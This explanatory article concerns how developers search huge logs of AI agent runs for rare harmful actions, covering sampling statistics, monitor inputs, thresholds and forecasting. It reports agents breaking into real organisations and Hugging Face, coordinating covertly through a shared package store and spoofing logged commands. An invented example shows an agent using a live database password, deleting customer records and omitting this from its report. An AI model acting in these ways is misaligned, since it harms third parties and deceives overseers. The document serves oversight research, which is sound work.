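# Detecting rare harmful actions in very large logs of agent trajectories

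## What agent logs contain and how they are searched

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 recorded runs of cybersecurity tests on its Claude models and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

An AI agent is a language model that works through software. It receives a task, runs commands, reads the results and continues until the task is done or something stops it. The software around the model records each run, and researchers call this record a trajectory, transcript or trace. These records can be very long. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the runs in which Claude attacked real systems each contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Large developers hold hundreds of millions of such records, nearly all of them harmless, and their staff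 could read only a small fraction. The prevalence of harmful episodes is their share of the log. Six harmful runs in 141,006 is a prevalence of about one in 23,500, counting only the runs that the search found.

### Inside a trajectory

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a payments program's nightly tests are failing and to fix them. The agent first writes out its reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. It notes that the tests can't reach the test database and decides to check the settings file. It then makes a tool call, a single action taken through software, to print the file. The result shows that the password for the test database has expired and that the file also contains a working password for the live customer database. The agent reasons that the two databases have the same structure and makes another tool call to run the tests with the live password.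 The result shows that all the tests passed and that their clean-up routine deleted 212 customer records. The agent tells the engineer that the tests work again.

The harmful act is the command that ran the tests, but by itself it looks like any other test run. Only the settings file shows that the password was the live one, and only the last result shows the damage. The closing message omits what the engineer most needed to know. If the agent knew it was overstepping, the evidence is most likely in its chain of thought.

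So it matters which parts of a trajectory a monitor receives. A monitor is a program, usually a language model with instructions, that reads agent activity and scores or flags it. OpenAI describes monitors that examine the available reasoning, the tool actions and sequences of activity. The description appears in its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. Anthropic gives the monitor less in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a monitor approves or refuses actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The developers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision,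 and they remove tool results because outsiders can plant hostile instructions there. When they tried putting both back, performance on a set of real dangerous actions fell. Removing them does deprive the monitor of context, and in the invented case above, such a monitor would never see the settings file.

The record may also be wrong. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 trajectories from the Hugging Face incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had successfully spoofed parts of roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale, by making one command appear where the machine had run another. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. These statements can both hold if a log accurately stores the text of a command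 that the agent has rigged to do something else, but anyone reading that log would still be misled about what the command did.

### What counts as one case

A single tool call is the smallest unit a searcher can count, and auto mode works at that level. In its July review, Anthropic counted six runs but reported them as three incidents, because four of the runs had attacked the same organisation.

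The Hugging Face incident fits neither way of counting well. OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the steps look harmless when read alone. In May, an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload a file it lacked. In July, one run opened four files in a public dataset, which is a routine action, but other agents had put those files there, and they contained output from Hugging Face's compromised machines. A monitor reading only that run might have found something in the chain of thought, but would have found little to flag in the actions alone.

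A workable unit is therefore the harmful episode, meaning a trajectory or group of linked trajectories in which an agent does something its operators would want stopped or investigated. The choice of unit affects every rate a developer publishes, since the July events can be counted as one episode or as 700 harmful trajectories.

### Misalignment, misuse and accident

This definition covers harmful actions whatever their cause. In misuse, a person wants the harm and asks for it, so the evidence is often in the instruction. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) collects misuse cases from December 2025 through August 2026. A misaligned agent does harm that nobody requested, and the evidence is in how its actions differ from the instruction. In an accident, the agent may follow its instructions faithfully in an environment that someone has set up wrongly, or it may mistake a shared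 resource for a disposable one. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. This is closer to misuse, except that the user is a victim.

Real cases can be hard to classify. In the July incidents, a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the prompt told Claude that they were not. Anthropic at first judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after rerunning the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. A search for only openly malicious reasoning would probably have missed these runs.

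The command alone is also not enough to tell whether an action was harmful. Deleting a set of branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, from a shared server is housekeeping if the user asked for exactly those branches to be deleted. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, the user had asked only to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, matched them against a pattern and issued the deletion, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The command could be identical in both cases, and the difference is whether the user authorized it. Monitors judge authorization badly. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's monitor had recognised the danger but then accepted some vague or earlier approval as consent.

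Cybersecurity tests make this even harder because the agent is told to attack. An exploit that is assigned work against the fictional target becomes a break-in if it is used against a real company with the same name. A search for attack commands would probably have flagged most of the July collection. Anthropic instead looked for signs that Claude had reached the internet.

### From log to response

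An offline monitor reads activity after it has happened, while a blocking monitor checks an action before it runs and can stop it. Auto mode is a blocking monitor, and so is the monitor that Anthropic built for its test environments after July. When the test-environment monitor detects an attempt to escape, it stops the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

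Blocking an action prevents the damage, but the monitor must decide quickly, without knowing what the agent will do next, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Auto mode reduces these interruptions by returning the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. Offline monitoring can examine the whole trajectory, including its consequences, and compare it with others, but it happens too late to prevent the loss of the 212 customer records.

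Most searches of past activity go through logging, selection, automated reading, filtering, human review and response, in that order, and an episode can be lost at any of these steps.

An agent's actions must be logged before anyone can search for them, and sometimes the logging fails. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a case in which an agent at Anthropic deleted computing jobs, and people found out from the deletion itself. The company believes that the agent meant to remove only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

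People and machines read only the stored runs that are selected for review. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but in general it ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. It meant its July review to be broad, but the review missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

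An automated monitor typically gives each trajectory a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), for instance, used scores from 0 to 1 and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. Monitors can also be wrong. Anthropic tested new offline monitors on its first three incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious one, in which Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The monitor classified the environment as a simulation because of Claude's written reasoning.

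Flags from the first reading are filtered because there are too many of them, but filtering can also discard real dangerous actions. Auto mode's figures show this tradeoff, although they come from a blocking monitor. Its fast filter missed 6.6% of 52 real dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. After a slower, more careful reading of the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The sample of 52 is small, but one would expect fewer false alarms and more misses, since a later stage can only discard flags.

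Human reviewers discard flags too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid testers. People approving an agent's commands one by one caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode caught it 89% of the time. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The result favours Anthropic's own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the gap may be narrower among careful engineers. These caveats explain the decline over a session less well.

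The last step is response. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network scanning in its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the package store to post messages to each other. Every earlier step had worked, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the same series of tests were inside Hugging Face's systems.

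### Counting hits and misses

A few ratios describe how well such a chain performs, and an invented log is enough to show them. It holds 12,500 trajectories, of which the monitor reads 10,000. Coverage, the share of activity that a monitor reads at all, is therefore 80%. Among the 10,000 trajectories that it reads, the counts are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
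| Harmless | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 115 | 9,885 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The remaining 25% is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that the monitor flags, here 100 of 9,980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that are harmful, here 15 of 115, or 13%. It is low because harmless trajectories outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to one.

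The 75% recall covers only the trajectories the monitor read. If the other 2,500 contain harmful ones at the same rate, there are five more, and the monitor has caught 15 of 25. If reviewers then wrongly dismiss three of those 15, people learn of 12 of the 25 harmful trajectories, slightly under half.

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real company. Developers test their monitors with synthetic attack transcripts, which are trajectories built to contain a harmful act. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, GovAI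 asks companies to publish a figure for each stage: the fraction of model output they monitor, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the review and escalation figures would be a poor guide to how real attacks are handled.

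## What a sample of a log can and cannot show

A developer who cannot read a whole log can read a random sample and infer what the rest contains. When harmful runs are as rare as one in 23,500, a sample supports weaker conclusions than most people expect.

The worked figures here come from Anthropic's July review, in which Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. The true number may be higher, but we treat it as six to simplify the arithmetic. For the same reason, we assume at first that anyone who opens a harmful run recognises it. We drop that second assumption later.

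### The chance of finding a case

If reviewers draw 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, each harmful run has a 0.71% chance of being in the sample. The probability that the sample misses all six harmful runs is about 0.9929⁶, or 95.8%, so the reviewers have about a 4% chance of seeing any of them.

A random sample that covers a fraction f of the log contains at least one of six harmful runs with probability 1 − (1 − f)⁶, and all six with probability f⁶. Both formulas are exact only if each of the six runs enters the sample independently of the others. This isn't quite true when reviewers never draw the same run twice, but the error is negligible in a log of this size.

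| Runs read | Share of log | Chance of at least one | Chance of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% | practically zero |
| 14,101 | 10% | 47% | 0.0001% |
| 55,420 | 39% | 95% | 0.4% |
| 70,503 | 50% | 98% | 1.6% |
| 126,905 | 90% | over 99.99% | 53% |
| 139,806 | 99.1% | practically certain | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful run, a reviewer has to sample about 39% of the log, or some 55,000 runs. A 95% chance of finding all six requires sampling over 99% of the log, which leaves only about 1,200 runs unread. Showing that a problem exists therefore takes a much smaller sample than showing how far it extends. The six runs came from three incidents, one of which accounted for four runs, and a sample of 55,000 has only a 13% chance of including a run from each incident. A company that has to notify every victim needs to scan nearly the whole log.

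Finding a first harmful run requires sampling a smaller fraction of a larger log. In a log of 100 million runs with the same prevalence, a random sample of about 70,000 runs, less than 0.1% of the log, has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful run. But the log would contain more than 4,000 harmful runs, and the sample would include about three of them.

Measuring the prevalence takes far more runs than finding one case. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation n ≈ p/ε², where p is the rate, ε is the acceptable standard error and n is the number of random trials. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 10 million trials. At a rate of one in 23,500, the same relative precision takes about 2.35 million runs, nearly 17 times as many as the July collection contained.

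### When a sample finds nothing

Most small samples of such a log will contain no harmful runs, but these samples still limit how high the prevalence could plausibly be. If the prevalence is p, a random sample of n runs contains no harmful runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the prevalence. The bound is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

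For 1,000 runs the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In the July log that would be about 420 harmful runs, seventy times the number Anthropic found. If the log held more than that, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none of them, but this does not make 420 a likely number. Reviewers who report "no harmful runs in a random sample of 1,000" have shown little more than that harmful runs are not common.

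The bound also assumes that the monitor or person reading the sample recognises every harmful run in it. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%, or nearly 850 runs. Few developers know this recognition rate well. One way to estimate it is to audit trajectories that nobody flagged.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, faced the same limit at OpenAI with much larger samples. They took conversations from earlier versions of ChatGPT, had a newer model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to count the replies that misbehaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments. They point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it would is about 10%. For GPT-5.4 they predicted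 that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of traffic, and their audit found none. The rule of three gives the same bound for 100,000 conversations. That bound would still allow up to 30,000 cases in a billion conversations.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Having a monitor read every run removes the sampling problem, but false alarms can then far outnumber correct flags. Suppose a monitor catches all six harmful runs in the July log and wrongly flags 1% of the 141,000 harmless ones. That produces 1,410 false alarms, so about 0.4% of the flags are correct. At ten minutes per flag, the reviewers would spend about 236 hours to confirm six cases.

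With prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate a, precision is rp / (rp + a(1 − p)). When harm is rare and recall is high, precision is about one half if the false-positive rate equals the prevalence. For half the flags in the July log to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 23,500. Better recall hardly improves precision, since at best it adds a few true positives to many false ones. A second monitor that passed only 1% of the false alarms would leave about 14, provided that its errors were independent of the first monitor's. But two language models reading the same misleading transcript may well make the same mistake.

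False alarms also distort estimates of prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample and estimate the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. If the true prevalence is p and the model has recall r and false-positive rate a, the expected share it labels as violations is rp + a(1 − p). At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of the labelled violations false. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives, as long as recall stays above a set level.

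If r and a are known, the true prevalence can be calculated as (reported share − a) / (r − a). This works for moderately rare events but would fail in the July log, where an error of 0.05 percentage points in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by about 70 runs and the true number is only six. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.05 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 150,000 hand-checked harmless runs, which is more than the log contains. At this prevalence, the flags themselves therefore have to be checked.

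### Sampling designs that favour suspicious runs

Reviewers who read a random sample spend nearly all their time on runs that look harmless and are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 of the 141,006 runs contain an outside internet address, and that five of the six harmful runs are among them. Reviewers who can read 1,000 runs could use stratified sampling, drawing 500 from the group with outside addresses and 500 from the rest. Their chance of finding at least one harmful run would be 23%, compared with 4% for a simple random sample of the same size. Drawing all 1,000 from the group with outside addresses would raise the chance to 41%, but would leave the other 131,006 runs unexamined.

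The stratified sample contains too many suspicious runs to represent the log, so its raw results mislead. On average it would suggest about 36 harmful runs in the log instead of six. The remedy is to weight each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson gave the general formula in 1952:

estimated number of harmful runs = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum is over the sampled runs. For each run i, yᵢ is 1 if the run is harmful and 0 if it is not, and πᵢ is the run's chance of being selected under the sampling design. Dividing the total by the size of the log estimates the prevalence. The formula is right on average because a harmful run with a one-in-twenty chance of selection enters the sum one time in twenty and then counts as 20. In the example, each harmful run counts as 20 if it is from the suspicious group and 262 if it is from the other group.

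An estimate that is right on average is little help when finds are this rare. It would be zero 77% of the time, usually 20 or 40 otherwise, and occasionally 262 or more, so no single sample would give anything close to six. Finding nothing also rules out less under this design. With only 500 runs sampled from the large group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% of that group, or about 790 harmful runs, compared with 420 for the whole log after a simple random sample of the same size. Reviewers have to choose between a better chance of finding a harmful run and a lower upper limit on how many there could be if they find none.

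Stratified samples work better for more common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examines 31,132 agent skills for security vulnerabilities. These skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people install to extend what an agent can do. Only 11.5% of skills contained scripts, but the researchers made them 40% of the sample to have enough to study. To restore the proportions, they gave each skill with scripts a weight of 0.115/0.40, or 0.29, and each of the others a weight of 0.885/0.60, or 1.48. They then multiplied each weight by a similar one for whichever of two websites the skill came from. The product is exact only if skills with scripts are equally common on both websites, within the population and within the sample. The study estimated that 26.1% of skills were vulnerable, so it did not have to base its estimate on one or two finds.

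Risk-weighted sampling replaces the groups with a score for each item. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to each post's risk score, multiply the result by the post's number of views, and sample posts with probability proportional to this weight. The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing enforcement models, but it affects only which posts the labeller sees. The labeller judges each post independently of the score, and the estimate divides by the post's chance of selection, so a poor score widens the margin of error but does not bias the estimate. The constant keeps every post's chance above zero, because weighting cannot correct for posts that could never be selected. For a log of agent runs, a monitor's suspicion score could serve as the risk score.

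Risk weighting has its own drawback. A harmful run that the scores rated as safe rarely enters the sample, but when it does, it may count as thousands of runs. Dobi and colleagues track this problem with the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the weight of each sampled item. If 990 of 1,000 sampled runs have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 1,000, the sample is only as informative as about 12 equally weighted runs. In their simulations, moderate reliance on the risk score worked well, but heavy reliance made the estimates much worse.

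All of these designs require a record of each run's chance of being selected. An investigator who opens whatever looks suspicious may find more harmful actions than any of these designs would, but nobody can tell how many unread runs each find represents. Williams and colleagues found that collections made this way are a poor guide to changes in frequency. OpenAI keeps a set of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For categories of forbidden content whose frequency later changed by at least half, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. Simulated replies to a uniform sample of ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

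### Sampling that learns from its finds

Adaptive sampling changes the sampling plan as results come in. Kim and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 variants made by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered around particular values. On one problem about juggling balls, the fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The method draws a batch of variants, makes the values that appear in failures more likely in the next batch, and repeats. It then weights each failure by its original probability of being drawn divided by its new one. Compared with uniform sampling, this reduced the number of model runs needed for the same precision by a factor of 156 in the best case and less than four in another.

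This method has more difficulty when harm is very rare. It learns only from failures, so if a batch contains none, the next batch follows the same plan. In the July log, a first batch of 1,000 would contain no failures 96% of the time. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures for a reliable estimate, so their gains come from failures that were rare but still common enough to learn from.

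Adaptive sampling can also concentrate audits in the wrong place. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) compares sampling designs on synthetic pools of 4,000 records, with an average of 100 audits each. In one scenario, the researchers introduced a change that none of the visible data revealed. When sampling favoured the places where errors had occurred before, the estimates had a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 89% of the time, compared with 94% for uniform sampling. The researchers built this case to be difficult, so it does not show how often the problem arises. But an agent that finds a new way to cause harm would produce much the same situation.

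Selection probabilities are also harder to recover, because each one depends on earlier finds. *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026) addresses this problem in public health, where officials can test only some locations each week and choose them partly by risk. The researchers simulate the selection step many times and count how often each location is chosen. They then weight each location by the inverse of that frequency and cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but reintroduces some bias. An agent developer could do the same if its selection program recorded the information available at each step, but the method would not work for trajectories an analyst picked on a hunch, because that choice can't be rerun.

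Drawing part of the sample purely at random limits the error that a bad risk model can cause. Kim and colleagues do this by mixing the original distribution into the learned one. If a fifth of the draws are purely random, no run can count for more than five times what it would in an ordinary random sample, however wrong its risk score is.

### Tool calls, trajectories and episodes

For the same reading budget, the chance of reading any part of a trajectory depends heavily on what the sampler draws. Suppose a monitor reads 0.2% of all tool calls, selecting each call independently. It will read at least one call from a 1,000-call trajectory with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Its chance of reading a harmful call is 0.2% if the trajectory contains one and about 4% if it contains 20.

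A company could accurately report that its monitor samples at least one call from 86% of long trajectories, even if the monitor reads almost none of the harmful actions. On average, it reads two of the 1,000 calls in each one. In the invented payments example, it would have to sample the one command that ran the tests with the live password, and even that command would look like an ordinary test run. Even if all 1,000 calls were harmful, a monitor that recognised only 10% of the harmful calls it sampled would catch the trajectory about 18% of the time.

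The 86% figure also assumes that calls are sampled independently. If the sampler selects unbroken blocks of 100 calls at the same overall rate, the chance that it includes any part of the trajectory falls to about 2%. If it selects whole trajectories, the chance falls to 0.2%, but the monitor then reads everything in each selected trajectory, including the settings file needed to understand the harmful command. Sampling scattered calls therefore suits harm that is frequent within a trajectory and obvious from a single action, while sampling whole trajectories suits harm that can be recognized only in context.

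Even a small random sample can include part of an attack that spans many trajectories. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a random 0.2% of trajectories would have included at least one of 700 such runs about 75% of the time. The reviewer would then have a single run, perhaps one that only opens four files in a public dataset, and would have to recognize that it was part of a larger coordinated attack.

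### Forecasting behaviour that the sample does not contain

If a sample records only whether each run was harmful, and none were, it can only support an upper bound on the rate of harmful runs. Graded scores contain more information because near misses show how the risk is distributed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such scores to predict failures in deployments far larger than the test set.

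Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that a model refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They rank the test prompts by this probability and study how the largest values grow as the number of prompts rises. For each prompt they compute a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

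log S(ψ) ≈ Aψ + B

Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The researchers fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + B)/A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. It therefore forecasts a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. The method can thus predict that a large deployment will contain a dangerous prompt even if the model never misbehaved on the test set.

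Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for harm in general. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their predictions for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of its actual probability. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average.

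These tests drew the small set and the large set from the same source, and the method depends heavily on that. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

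They trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input. If one kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest but too rare to appear in the test set, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the test scores don't reveal the gap. To study this, they built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. They then retrained the model until its worst failures followed the line, which cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in this game. Retraining offers little to someone searching an existing log, because it can't change runs that have already happened.

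In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness, the use of one fixed answer to stand for all harmful ones. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is again inverse weighting, applied to replies instead of runs. The method matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. It is needed because a few ordinary samples can miss harmful answers that appear over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

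Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen requests, and the forecasts fitted well. This was a fairly easy test of extrapolation, because the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. They also divided 25 paraphrases of each request at random between the two sets, so most requests must have had versions in both.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in steps. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of responses, generate new prompts near the ones that caused them, find the most extreme tenth of the new responses, and multiply the fractions. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 model runs to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. But the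 prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

None of these forecasts has yet been tested on logs of long agent runs, which pose two further problems. The first is that a log records what an agent did once, so estimating how likely it was to do something worse requires rerunning it many times in a faithful copy of its surroundings. Jones and colleagues suggest their method could extend to live monitoring, with the highest elicitation probability so far as a warning sign. A monitor's suspicion scores would be much easier to collect, but extrapolating them with a straight line would forecast the transcript most alarming to the monitor, which may not be the most harmful one. The second problem is the one Schwarzer and Niekum found. The break-ins Anthropic found in July depended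 on a misconfigured internet connection, and no extrapolation from correctly isolated runs would have predicted them.

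## Experiments with monitors that read one trajectory at a time

Most of the calculations so far assume that a reviewer who opens a harmful trajectory will recognise it as harmful. The reviewer of a large log is usually a language model, and researchers measure its accuracy by testing it on trajectories whose correct labels they already know.

### From transcript to flag

A prompted monitor is a general-purpose language model given a written instruction but no special training for the job. The developer's software first lays the trajectory out as text, with the user's request followed by each tool call and its result, and may leave parts out. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) removed the agent's chain of thought, because written reasoning can misrepresent what drives a model's decisions and future models may not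 write any.

The monitor's instruction defines what counts as suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used one modelled on an earlier benchmark. Under this instruction, the agent may use all its tools, and looking at sensitive information is never suspicious in itself, but sharing it externally or misusing it is. The instruction also includes a suggested test, which is whether a human supervisor would want to see the behaviour. Such wording limits what the monitor can find. Taken literally, the line "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious" would excuse the agent that deleted branches on a shared server after a vague request to clean up.

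The monitor then writes out its analysis and ends with a suspicion score. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 and 100 mean certainty and 50 means complete uncertainty, and instructs the monitor to give precise figures instead of multiples of five. Storf and colleagues used whole numbers from 1 to 10 and found that this worked much better than a yes-or-no answer when false alarms had to be few. A score lets the developer, rather than the model, set the threshold for raising an alarm.

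In the notation of *Back to Basics* (2026), the monitor M receives the user's task x and some view T′ of the trajectory, and returns a score s = M(x, T′). The developer chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α, scores a set of harmless runs, and sets a threshold q that only a fraction α of their scores exceed. A person then reviews any trajectory with s > q. One monitor is better than another if it catches more harmful runs at the same α.

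Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer scores 10,000 harmless runs on a ten-point scale and will accept a false-positive rate of 1%. If 40 runs score 9 or more and 350 score 8 or more, a threshold of 9 gives a rate of 0.4% and a threshold of 8 gives 3.5%, with no option in between. A finer scale helps if the model spreads its scores across it. The threshold is also suitable only for the kind of run used to set it. One set on ordinary coding sessions would probably flag far too many cybersecurity tests. To set a threshold for a false-positive rate as low as the one needed for the July log, the developer would have to score several hundred thousand harmless runs.

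No threshold removes the tradeoff between missed harm and false alarms, because the scores of harmful and harmless runs overlap. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranked monitors' alarms by score in four settings and found true and false alarms mixed throughout the ranking. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared models and found that those that missed less misbehaviour often raised more false alarms. A low miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

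To take both into account, Storf and colleagues average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. On this measure, a perfect monitor scores 1, random guessing scores 0.1, and their best monitors scored about 0.87. But a 20% false-positive rate would produce some 28,000 false alarms in the July log, and most of the range they average over would be unusable there.

### How much the monitor should see

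Auto mode's monitor worked better without the agent's prose and the tool results. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested the same choice of inputs on eight models, which acted as blocking monitors and judged every tool call. The calls came from 100 trajectories of penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. Each task tempted the agent to cross a boundary that the user had set, such as a ban on touching a particular machine. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 calls, and by majority vote 7.7% were violations.

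The table gives recall for four of the models, followed by precision where the monitor flagged enough calls for it to mean much.

| Monitor | General policy only | Policy and user's request | Also earlier tool calls | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 79%, 40% | 87%, 50% | 86%, 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 94%, 39% | 86%, 45% | 84%, 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 81%, 42% | 43%, 58% | 44%, 58% |
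| GPT-5.4-mini | 25% | 87%, 35% | 76%, 28% | 63%, 26% |

A monitor given only general rules is nearly useless here, because the user's request determines which actions are allowed. Context beyond the request helped some models and harmed others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, improved on both measures when given the earlier calls. Sonnet 4.6 flagged far fewer calls and missed more than half the violations. GPT-5.4-mini got worse on both measures. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences may be noise, but a fall in recall from 81% to 44% is too large to dismiss.

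The experts disagreed about some calls. The average tester reached an F1 of 0.78 when scored against the majority of the other testers. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The best monitor reached 0.66.

### Accuracy on long transcripts

The trajectories in that experiment averaged 49 calls. Coding agents produce much longer ones, often over 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Martin and Roger point out in *Classifier Context Rot* that earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000 tokens.

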